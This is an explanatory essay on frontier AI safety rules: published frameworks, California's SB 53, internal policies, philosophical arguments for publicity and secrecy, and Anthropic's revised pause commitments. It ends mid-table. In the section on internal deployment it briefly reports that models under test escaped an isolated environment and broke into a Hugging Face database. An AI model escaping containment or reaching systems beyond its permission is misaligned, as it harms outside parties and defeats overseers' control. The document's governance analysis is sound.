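# Published AI safety standards and unpublished internal policies

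## What are the rules for frontier AI, and who can read them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These models write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers and regulators worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or could act outside its developer's control. To address these dangers, legislatures have passed a few statutes, standards bodies write technical standards, and the companies publish policies on how they test models and when they withhold them from release. The companies also have internal policies, which are rules, procedures and guidance that their staff apply and the public cannot read.

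The published rules are recent. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). California has legally required large developers to publish theirs since January 2026. Outsiders have far more to read than they did three years ago, but they may still not be able to tell which rule a company applied when it released a particular model, or when it let its own staff use the model months earlier.

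### The layers of rules

The table is ordered roughly from the rules outsiders can read most easily to those they can hardly read at all. Technical standards are slightly out of order because many cost money, but they belong next to the statutes that rely on them.

| Layer | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Legislatures | The developers that the statute covers | Anyone | The legislature |
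| Technical standards | Committees of standards bodies | Nobody, until a law, a contract or a company adopts them | Often only buyers | The standards body |
| Safety frameworks | The developer | The developer, by its own promise and in some places by law | Anyone | The developer |
| Usage policies | The developer | Customers and users | Anyone | The developer |
| Behaviour specifications | The developer | Staff who train and test the model | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | The developer |
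| System cards and risk reports | The developer, sometimes an outside evaluator | Nobody; they record tests, risks and safeguards | Anyone, except for passages removed before publication | Their authors |
| Internal procedures | Managers and safety staff | Staff | Staff, and outsiders whom the company lets in | Management |
| Decisions in single cases | Senior managers, on advice from staff | The teams that work on the model | The people involved, unless the company announces the decision | The same managers |

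The main American statute is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to secure safety. Its central clause requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. This is fairly typical of the bills that have passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills failed and that those that became law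 mirror what the industry was already doing.

In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with California's requirement that developers publish their frameworks.

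Governments do not always publish their rules either. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing new models by the beginning of August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House kept the text confidential, so outsiders could not tell what standards companies are asked to meet.

Technical standards describe in detail how to do something properly, such as managing risk or securing a computer system. Bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write them in committee and charge for copies of many of them.

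A safety framework is a published document that describes how a developer tests for severe risks and which safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most follow an if-then pattern: the company names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises stronger protections once a model has it. Some developers have more than one framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework because SB 53 required one, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy.

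AI companies can change their own safety frameworks. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, starting in September 2023 and ending with version 3.4. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers should treat a text the company can change at any time as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

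Changes to these policies are hard to track. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find and identified nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a different text at the same address or under the same version number. Two of the nine changed a commitment in substance. He also compared revisions with the companies' own explanations of them. By a strict standard, the explanations missed 64% of the material changes; if mentioning the general type of change is enough, they missed 30%. Language models did much of the coding and no second human checked it, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the finding that files were replaced does not depend on that coding.

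Usage policies and behaviour specifications govern everyday use. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how the model should respond to users, and the developer uses it in training or evaluating the model. Companies also vary in how open they are about these documents. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies and includes a mark for this openness.

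A company can move a risk from one layer of rules to another. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would no longer handle the risk of persuasion by AI under its safety framework. It would instead rely on the Model Spec, a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its continuing investigations into misuse. Outsiders can read the Model Spec and the restriction, but internal procedures govern how investigators decide that an account is running an influence operation. There is good reason not to publish those procedures, since they could help the people running such operations avoid detection.

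Developers publish a system card with a model to report on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a "model card". Unlike a framework, it describes one model at one moment. Stelling and colleagues left system cards out of their assessment because a test in last year's card may have been a one-off experiment, whereas a framework formally commits the developer to keep testing. Risk reports are newer and cover more than one release. Anthropic now plans to produce one every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

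Outside organizations also write risk reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is based on a pilot study of the AI agents that four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use internally. It states that, except where noted, none of the information METR saw that was withheld from publication mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore learn something about how much difference there is between what METR saw and what it published, but not what was withheld.

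### Inside the company

The remaining layers matter most for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Internal deployment also affects people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this kind of event to a test flight that crashes onto people who never boarded.

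Four months later, OpenAI described its internal process in some detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, "may" review the resulting determinations, and a board committee may oversee them. Knowing that a review is required doesn't tell readers what a model must do to pass it, and the word "may" leaves open which determinations the group must see.

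Some internal rules are still being written. In September 2026, OpenAI issued guidelines that covered one phase of training but not internal or external deployment. It said it was still working on a framework to codify its use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Until a company turns its practices or unwritten judgements into written rules, even its own staff have no settled text to consult.

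The bottom row of the table covers decisions about one model at a particular time. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The public hears of such decisions when a company chooses to announce them. Anthropic, for example, announced that it had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a blog post that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before such training, and that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Companies have good reason to publicise a delay, because it makes them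 look careful, but they lack that incentive when they decide to go ahead despite a colleague's doubts.

### How many developers have published a framework

In September 2026, Zhu counted twelve companies with published frontier AI safety policies. METR had listed the same number in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the number at "at least 12" in November 2025 and said that it had more than doubled during that year. The total seems not to have changed since then.

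Four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments, and the twelve above are all among the resulting twenty. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six other signatories that had published nothing by the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had issued a framework for AI on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, and was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. It also found none at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which had never signed the commitments.

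### Availability, determinacy and congruence

Counting documents measures only one thing a reader might want from a rule. Three tests are needed to cover the rest.

- **Availability** is whether anyone can obtain and read the rule, without permission or payment.
- **Determinacy** is whether a reader of the rule can tell what it requires in a particular case.
- **Congruence** is whether what is done matches the rule as declared. The term comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who counted a match between official action and declared rule among the conditions for having a legal system at all.

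Suppose a company posts this rule on its website: "Before we release a model, we will test whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. If it can, we will release it only with adequate safeguards." Anyone can read the rule for free, so it counts as available.

Suppose the tests show that the new model can help a novice, and engineers build a filter that stops 96 of 100 test attempts to get the dangerous help. A reader of the published rule cannot tell whether the company may release the model, because "adequate" could mean 90% or 99.9%. A two-page internal guidance note sets the mark at 95%, so staff can tell that the filter is adequate. The published rule therefore fails on determinacy, and the public cannot read the note that would fix it.

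Suppose a competitor then announces a launch while the company's next model still needs ten more days of testing. An executive signs an exception, and the company releases the model on Friday with the tests unfinished. This breaks the rule however "adequate" is interpreted, because the rule requires testing before release. The rule now fails on congruence, since the company's practice doesn't match it. The website still carries the same sentence, so people who read it will believe that the tests came first.

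Real frameworks have wording close to the invented rule. OpenAI's requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a highly capable model, and its advisory group and management decide what is sufficient in each case. Readers also can't assume that a term means the same thing in different companies' frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the levels at which companies promise stronger measures as chosen ad hoc, with limited justification.

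Congruence can also fail in practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a government summary of the international report, says more generally that implementation "can be mixed".

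The tests also interact, because it is hard to show that anyone has broken a vague rule. Stelling and colleagues argue that loose commitments across the twelve frameworks leave outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or to establish afterwards whether it did what it promised. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

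Anyone who has the text can judge availability and, with some effort, determinacy. Judging congruence, or whether a company's practice matches its text, requires evidence from inside the company. A company may follow stricter internal practices than it has published, or it may publish detailed promises and neglect them. Stelling and colleagues scored the documents at face value, and they concede that outsiders cannot tell these two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

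## Why should safety rules be public, and when may they be secret?

The main arguments for making rules public come from legal and political philosophy and were made mostly with states in mind. Some of them fit an AI company much better than others.

### Fuller: rules that people have to follow

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller told a story about Rex, an inept king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. The blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists them. One is failing to publicise the rules, or at least to make them available to the people who must follow them. Another is announcing one set of rules and administering a different one, which is a failure of congruence. Fuller held that nobody can have a duty to obey a rule that the ruler has kept secret from them.

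Fuller had discussed secret rules earlier in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), an essay partly about law under the Nazis. He could imagine "no greater legal monstrosity" than a secret statute, but he thought almost every modern state had a milder problem. Government agencies give their staff unpublished directions, often honestly believing that these concern only internal organization, and they turn out to affect citizens' rights. *Government in Ignorance of the Law*, a plea in the Harvard Law Review for better publication of executive regulations, had already made this complaint in the United States, and the US Freedom of Information Act later restricted such secret law.

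Fuller also noticed that officials can destroy a published law without changing its text, by issuing an unpublished instruction on how to interpret it. Similarly, a company might promise "adequate" safeguards on its website while an internal note defines "adequate" as blocking 95% of dangerous requests. Management could then lower the threshold to 60% without changing the published promise.

In *Publicity and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Bruno Celano gives two reasons why it matters that people know the rules. Rules cannot guide people who have never heard of them, and it is unjust, other things being equal, to punish someone for breaking a rule that nobody made known to them. The second reason applies to rules that people cannot work out for themselves. Most people can work out that they shouldn't steal, but nobody could arrive at a specific figure such as 95% through moral reflection.

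One objection is that publication doesn't give people notice. The US Supreme Court defends its way of reading statutes by arguing that it lets ordinary people read the law and learn their obligations. *The Fair Notice Fiction* (Cross 2024) disputes this. If hardly anyone reads statutes, presumably even fewer read a company's safety framework.

Fuller's argument about notice is harder to apply to safety frameworks, because the public doesn't have to follow them. Their rules on testing and release bind the company's staff, who can read the internal version. The argument fits usage policies best, since a user who loses an account for breaking an unpublished rule has much the same complaint as Rex's subjects. The public needs to see the safety framework so that it can check what the company is doing.

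Celano also thinks that publicity requires common knowledge, and this point does carry over. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the rule, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He imagines a state that sends every citizen a copy of the law in a sealed envelope, so that everyone knows the law but nobody knows whether anyone else does. Private briefings are much like those envelopes. Suppose two developers would each delay a risky release if they were sure that the other had bound itself to the same threshold. If each shows its threshold only to a regulator, neither can be sure.

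### Bentham: watching people with power

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, gave a reason that suits safety frameworks better. In his *Essay on Political Tactics* (*The Works of Jeremy Bentham, vol. 2*), he argued that legislators are more likely to do their duty if the public can watch them. This reason applies even if readers don't have to obey the rules. It also withstands Cross's objection, because a few journalists, researchers and rival companies can watch on everyone else's behalf.

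*Vigilance and Confidence* (2017) finds that trust and distrust go together in Bentham's theory. The same seems true for AI companies, because a promise that nobody can check gives people little reason to trust the company that made it, even if its staff are sincere.

Bentham also complained, in *Of Promulgation of the Laws*, that unwritten law "governs without existing". He said that the learned can guess at it, but an unlearned citizen can never know it. A company has unwritten rules of this kind if its senior staff decide on releases by a shared sense of what is safe enough, and it would have to write those rules down before it could publish them.

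People who are being watched start to perform for whoever is watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voting was not always secret, and that the move away from open voting set off a debate in 19th-century Britain. A tenant who votes in front of his landlord may vote as the landlord likes. Similarly, an engineer who would write "I don't think this model is safe" in a private memo may leave the sentence out if investors will read it. Incident reports raise the same worry about candour. This is a good argument for keeping drafts and internal disagreements private, but a much weaker one for hiding the rule that the engineer was applying.

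Bentham also favored publicity with exceptions. He allowed secrecy where publication would help an enemy. The worry that publishing safety rules could help people misuse AI models is roughly the same.

### Kant: principles that nobody could admit to

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with being made public. If someone can't reveal a maxim without defeating their own purpose or provoking everyone to oppose them, he reasoned, that is because the maxim is unjust.

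One of his examples is a state that promises to aid an ally but privately reserves the right to break the promise if its own survival is at stake. If the state announced this principle, other states would avoid the alliance or band together against it. The invented company did something similar when an executive signed an exception because a competitor had announced a launch. Its real maxim was "we finish testing before release unless a rival gets there first". The company could hardly have published that maxim and kept the credit for its original promise.

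The test seems to rule out some legitimate secrets. A restaurant inspector can't announce the date of a surprise visit without defeating its purpose. A common reply is to apply the test to the policy instead of the single act. A city can openly say that it inspects kitchens without warning, and most people will approve. Likewise, an AI company can announce that it keeps its test questions private and explain why.

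Kant himself admitted a more serious limit of the test. A maxim that fails it is unjust, but one that passes may be unjust too, because someone with decidedly superior power doesn't need to hide his plans. A developer far enough ahead of its competitors could openly announce that it will release whatever it likes.

The test is also hypothetical, so a company can pass if it could publish its maxim, even if it never does. Executives who imagine the public's reaction are then judging their own case. Kant's test gives outsiders good grounds to ask whether a company can publicly state its reason for keeping a rule secret, but it doesn't give them a right to read every rule.

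### Do these arguments apply to a private company?

Unlike a state, a company can't imprison anyone, and its customers can go to a competitor. Private organisations of all kinds also keep their internal rules to themselves. Grant (2007), in *Promulgation and the law*, asks whether a state has to publish a law for it to be a law. That question doesn't apply to a company's guidance note, because the note isn't a law.

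The objection is right for many of a company's decisions. If a model is too expensive or refuses too many harmless requests, customers can leave, and the company has no special duty to publish how it chose the price.

People can't protect themselves from the dangers that safety frameworks cover by cancelling a subscription. Someone who catches a disease that a terrorist made with a model's help didn't agree to the risk, and may never have used the model or heard of the company. Internal deployment and testing can also harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's database.

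However, this reply doesn't show that companies should have to publish their internal policies. Chemical plants also put their neighbours at risk, and governments mostly deal with that by setting rules and sending inspectors, without making every plant publish its operating manual. Third-party risk is a reason for someone outside the company to check its decisions, but that person could be an inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

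At least some safety rules should be public because of who writes them. An inspector at a chemical plant can usually apply regulations that the public can read. California's SB 53 leaves most of a safety framework's content to the developer, then allows fines if the developer breaks its own framework. The developer is in effect writing a rule that the state will enforce, so the arguments for publishing laws apply almost as strongly to the framework. Those arguments are weaker for the developer's other internal policies, and confidential inspection may often be enough for them, unless a policy changes what the published framework means.

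### Dan-Cohen: different rules for different listeners

Officials sometimes do better by departing from the announced rule, which is a problem for Fuller's demand for congruence. The law professor Meir Dan-Cohen offers a theory that helps with this in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). He starts from Bentham's observation that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to have thieves hanged are separate laws with different audiences. Dan-Cohen calls the first a conduct rule, addressed to the people whose behaviour it guides, and the second a decision rule, addressed to the officials who judge that behaviour.

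He then imagines that the public and the officials live in two soundproof rooms, a condition he calls "acoustic separation". Lawmakers can send a different message into each room.

His first example is duress, where a person commits a crime because someone has threatened them. If the law excuses such people, others who know this may give in to threats too easily. If the law doesn't excuse them, it punishes people for doing what the judge might have done in their place. In the soundproof world, lawmakers avoid both problems by telling the public only that the crime is forbidden and telling judges to spare anyone who acted under duress.

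No real legal system fully separates the rules the public hears from the rules officials apply, but Dan-Cohen thinks that real systems can be understood as partly doing so. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), an online guide to legal theory, describes how judges might do it: they write boldly that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse an ignorant defendant in technical language few laypeople will follow. Dan-Cohen doesn't recommend the practice. He concludes that it is compatible with the rule of law and that this compatibility only highlights the practice's moral dilemmas.

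The distinction fits usage policies well. "Do not use our model to develop weapons" is a conduct rule, and every user should be able to read it. The company also needs decision rules, such as how many suspicious requests trigger a review and what a moderator should do about a toxicology student whose homework looks alarming. If those rules were public, people who want weapons would use them to stay just below the limits. Dan-Cohen saw that even in his imaginary world, people might guess the decision rules from the pattern of decisions. Secrecy therefore slows evasion but doesn't end it, since a user with fifty accounts can guess the rules by watching which accounts the company closes.

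Release decisions are different because the rule guides the developer, whose own managers also judge whether it has complied. Policing is a closer legal parallel than theft because its conduct rules limit people with power, and *Counter-Revolution in Constitutional Criminal Procedure?* adapts Dan-Cohen's distinction to it. But a court can decide the consequences when the police break a rule, and a company that reviews its own release has no court to do this.

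Dan-Cohen argues that when a decision rule is more lenient than the conduct rule, nobody is likely to complain, since no defendant minds escaping an expected punishment. Kerr (2026), in *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress*, observes that reliance and fair warning don't fit excuses like duress. But when an AI company secretly holds itself to a softer standard than the one it publishes, the risk falls on strangers who were counting on the published standard, and they would certainly complain if they found out. Dan-Cohen's argument therefore supports secrecy about how a company catches misusers, but gives almost no support to a secret, softer standard for the company's own releases.

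### What secrecy protects

Preventing evasion and protecting security are two of the four common reasons for keeping a rule private. A description of how a company guards its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could help a thief steal them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

Some documents also contain dangerous technical detail. To test whether a model can help make a pathogen, experts write difficult questions with correct answers, and publishing these would make the answers available to anyone. Developers might also train later models on the published questions, accidentally or deliberately, and a high score would then be very weak evidence of what a model can do.

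The last reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets, and it is the weakest one for safety rules. Trade secrecy keeps competitors from copying a company's work, but the public is better off if they copy a good safety test. The reason is stronger when publishing a rule would reveal something else, such as the strengths of an unreleased model or how much computing power the company plans to use.

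These reasons for secrecy apply to particular passages and numbers, and they rarely justify withholding a whole document. They are also easy to abuse, because the company often decides for itself what is too sensitive to publish and can call a rule a security risk when it is merely embarrassing. It therefore makes sense to judge each piece of content separately.

### Five kinds of content

A capability threshold is the point at which a company promises stronger protections. The invented company might define it as "a novice with the model completes most steps of making a known pathogen". Knowing this definition doesn't help anyone make the pathogen. A list of the steps might, but the company can keep that list secret. The public gains a great deal from knowing the threshold, because without it nobody outside the company can tell when the promised protections apply.

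The 95% mark for the filter should be public, like the threshold. A misuser would learn from it that some requests may get through, but he could find that out by trying. The company's filter met the mark by stopping 96 of 100 test attempts. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, a persistent user needs about 25 attempts on average to get one answer. People may reasonably find this inadequate, but they can object only if they know the mark.

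Publishing the rule about who makes safety decisions does almost no harm. Attackers gain little from learning that the head of safety must approve a release or that the chief executive can overrule her. Naming individuals could expose them to harassment, but the company can name their posts instead. It is hard to think of a reason other than embarrassment to keep the rule secret. Readers learn from it whether the person who judges the safeguards is also responsible for meeting the launch date, and who can approve exceptions.

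Whether to publish test results is harder to decide. The public has a lot to gain from seeing them, because they are some of the best evidence of whether the company kept its promise. The risk depends on detail and timing. It is small for a score but could be large for a transcript in which the model explains a difficult laboratory step. Publishing a bad result before the safeguards work could also show misusers which model is most worth attacking. The company can deal with both problems by publishing only the score and, where necessary, waiting until it has fixed the weakness. But readers can't tell from a score of 40% whether the questions were hard or easy, so someone outside the company has to see the questions.

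There is a stronger case for keeping misuse-detection settings secret. If the company reviews an account after three suspicious requests in a day, a careful misuser who knows this will send only two. Most people would gain very little from knowing the number. In case the system flags them by mistake, they need the conduct rule, a warning that they could lose their account, and a way to appeal. The company can also publish how many accounts it suspends and how many it restores on appeal, which gives some idea of how often it makes mistakes without helping anyone stay under the limit.

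Security architecture is the most dangerous of the five to publish. A network plan and a list of the staff who can reach the model's weights could save an attacker weeks of work, and few members of the public could judge whether the plan was any good. A company also can't take back a published document or a stolen model, whereas it can publish a secret document later. Still, a company shouldn't rely on defences that would fail once someone described them. Cryptographers design ciphers assuming that the enemy knows how they work and lacks only the key. The company can safely tell the public what kind of attacker it expects to keep out, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Once it has closed the gaps found by the outside testers it hired, it can also safely say whether they managed to get in.

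## What do companies' published safety frameworks commit them to?

Most safety frameworks go back to the commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be open with the public about how they carry this out, except where publishing information would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

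Under this wording, a company must weigh commercial sensitivity against the public's interest, so it can't justify withholding a safety rule just by calling it commercially sensitive. But the signatories didn't appoint anyone to check these judgments, so each company decides for itself whether withholding a rule is justified.

Three signatories, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, also published frameworks without capability thresholds, the central element. When METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025, it found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

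### Five frameworks side by side

The rules on biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare. In the table below, the first row comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the second from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The rest comes from METR's comparison, except Google DeepMind's rule on release. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes that rule from the company's February 2025 framework.

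| Developer | What triggers the rule | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as its present filters, access controls and security measures |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Hold the model back until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
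| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Release the model generally only after a company body finds the safety case adequate |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat scenario | Stop development if the model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
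| xAI | Results on quantitative measures that xAI "may utilize" | Halt deployment under some conditions; METR found none for halting development |

The frameworks make it fairly clear what kind of capability worries these companies, but it is harder to tell when a particular model has it. "Counterfactual" assistance is help that the person couldn't have got otherwise, so whether a model provides it depends heavily on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when another company releases a new model.

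Meta's threshold may depend on what competitors have released, because it covers only outcomes that a model would "uniquely" enable. If a rival had already released a model that helps novices make a pathogen, Meta could argue that its own equally helpful model doesn't uniquely enable anything and so hasn't reached the threshold. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry over time.

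The triggers also depend on what the company believes about its own model. Collman and his co-authors show this by adding the missing words to sentences from the frameworks, such as "we assess to" before "pose" where Google DeepMind writes about models that "pose risks of severe harm". The difference matters because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model lacks it. Someone may later get better results with a cleverer prompt or more training. Anthropic's policy is more explicit, and counts a model as "highly capable" if the company concludes that it has crossed the relevant threshold.

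The required responses are even less specific than the triggers. OpenAI said its 2025 revision strengthened the requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that revision, praises the clearer structure and the prominence given to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The word "adequate" in the invented company's rule has the same problem.

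### Who decides, and what they may leave out

At OpenAI, staff recommend safeguards, and leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

Anthropic's decision-makers need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, if their case relies heavily on marginal risk. This is the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Most other developers are less clear about who must approve a decision. Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell from the frameworks who makes the final decision or can veto it.

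Anthropic also gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which someone has to do because no policy can anticipate every case. However, Anthropic has not promised to publish these interpretations, so an outside reader could know less than an employee about what the policy currently means.

Anthropic may remove passages from the public version of its risk reports to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or protect someone's privacy. The reasons "include but are not limited to" these, so Anthropic may redact for other reasons too. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. When it uses outside reviewers, it asks them whether the redactions fairly balance its interests against the public's. The Seoul signatories promised to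 weigh roughly the same interests.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. It redacts the public version, as it does with its evidence. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its own progress openly.

All twelve frameworks provide for updates. Anthropic can change its policy only with approval from its board, which must consult the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI can adjust its requirements without rewriting its framework if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the adjustment doesn't increase the overall risk.

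### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's policy centered on a commitment that applied regardless of what anyone else did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic had already dropped a supporting promise while its promise to pause was still in place. The original 2023 text committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Collman and his co-authors point out that this commitment was gone by March 2025, and that no other company had included anything like it.

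Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version changed the main promise by separating what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

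Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops to build better safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

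Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

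Neither promise covers an ordinary race between AI companies. If Anthropic and a rival were three months apart and the rival's safeguards were poor, Anthropic wouldn't have a safe lead and its competitors wouldn't all be careful, so its promises wouldn't require a delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

The two promises are also narrower than they look, because of how Anthropic defines "highly capable". The phrase doesn't cover a model just because it could help a novice make a biological weapon. It covers models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, which a model can do in two ways:

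- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably have to do with AI doing the research. Anthropic takes this to mean at least double the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of such progress would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means reaching a factor of about 81 in one year. This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

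In July 2026, Anthropic clarified how the second test applies if AI tools greatly speed up research while another factor, such as a chip shortage, slows it down by the same amount. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend in progress might well continue instead of accelerating. That is a reasonable reading of a test meant to detect runaway progress. But the threshold also determines when the promises to delay apply, so a technical clarification like this can change how much the company has committed to.

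There is a fair case for the new policy. Under pressure, a company might break a promise to stop regardless of competitors, and people who relied on that promise would be worse off than if they had never heard it. Anthropic also announced its exception in advance, whereas the invented company made one privately when a rival announced a launch. Because Anthropic's readers know that its behaviour depends on its rivals, its policy does better on Kant's test.

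The case against conditional promises is that if every developer will stop only when the others are safe or far behind, then in a close race nobody has to stop. The conditions are also hard for outsiders to check, because the public rarely has the information needed to judge whether Anthropic has "clear evidence" about a competitor's next model. Anthropic admits that it, too, will often have too little information to know whether the scenario applies.

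Four more versions followed within five months, all of them listed in METR's *Published company policies*.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworked the research threshold; added that Anthropic may consider pausing in situations its promises don't cover |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
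| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refined the rules on updates about single models |
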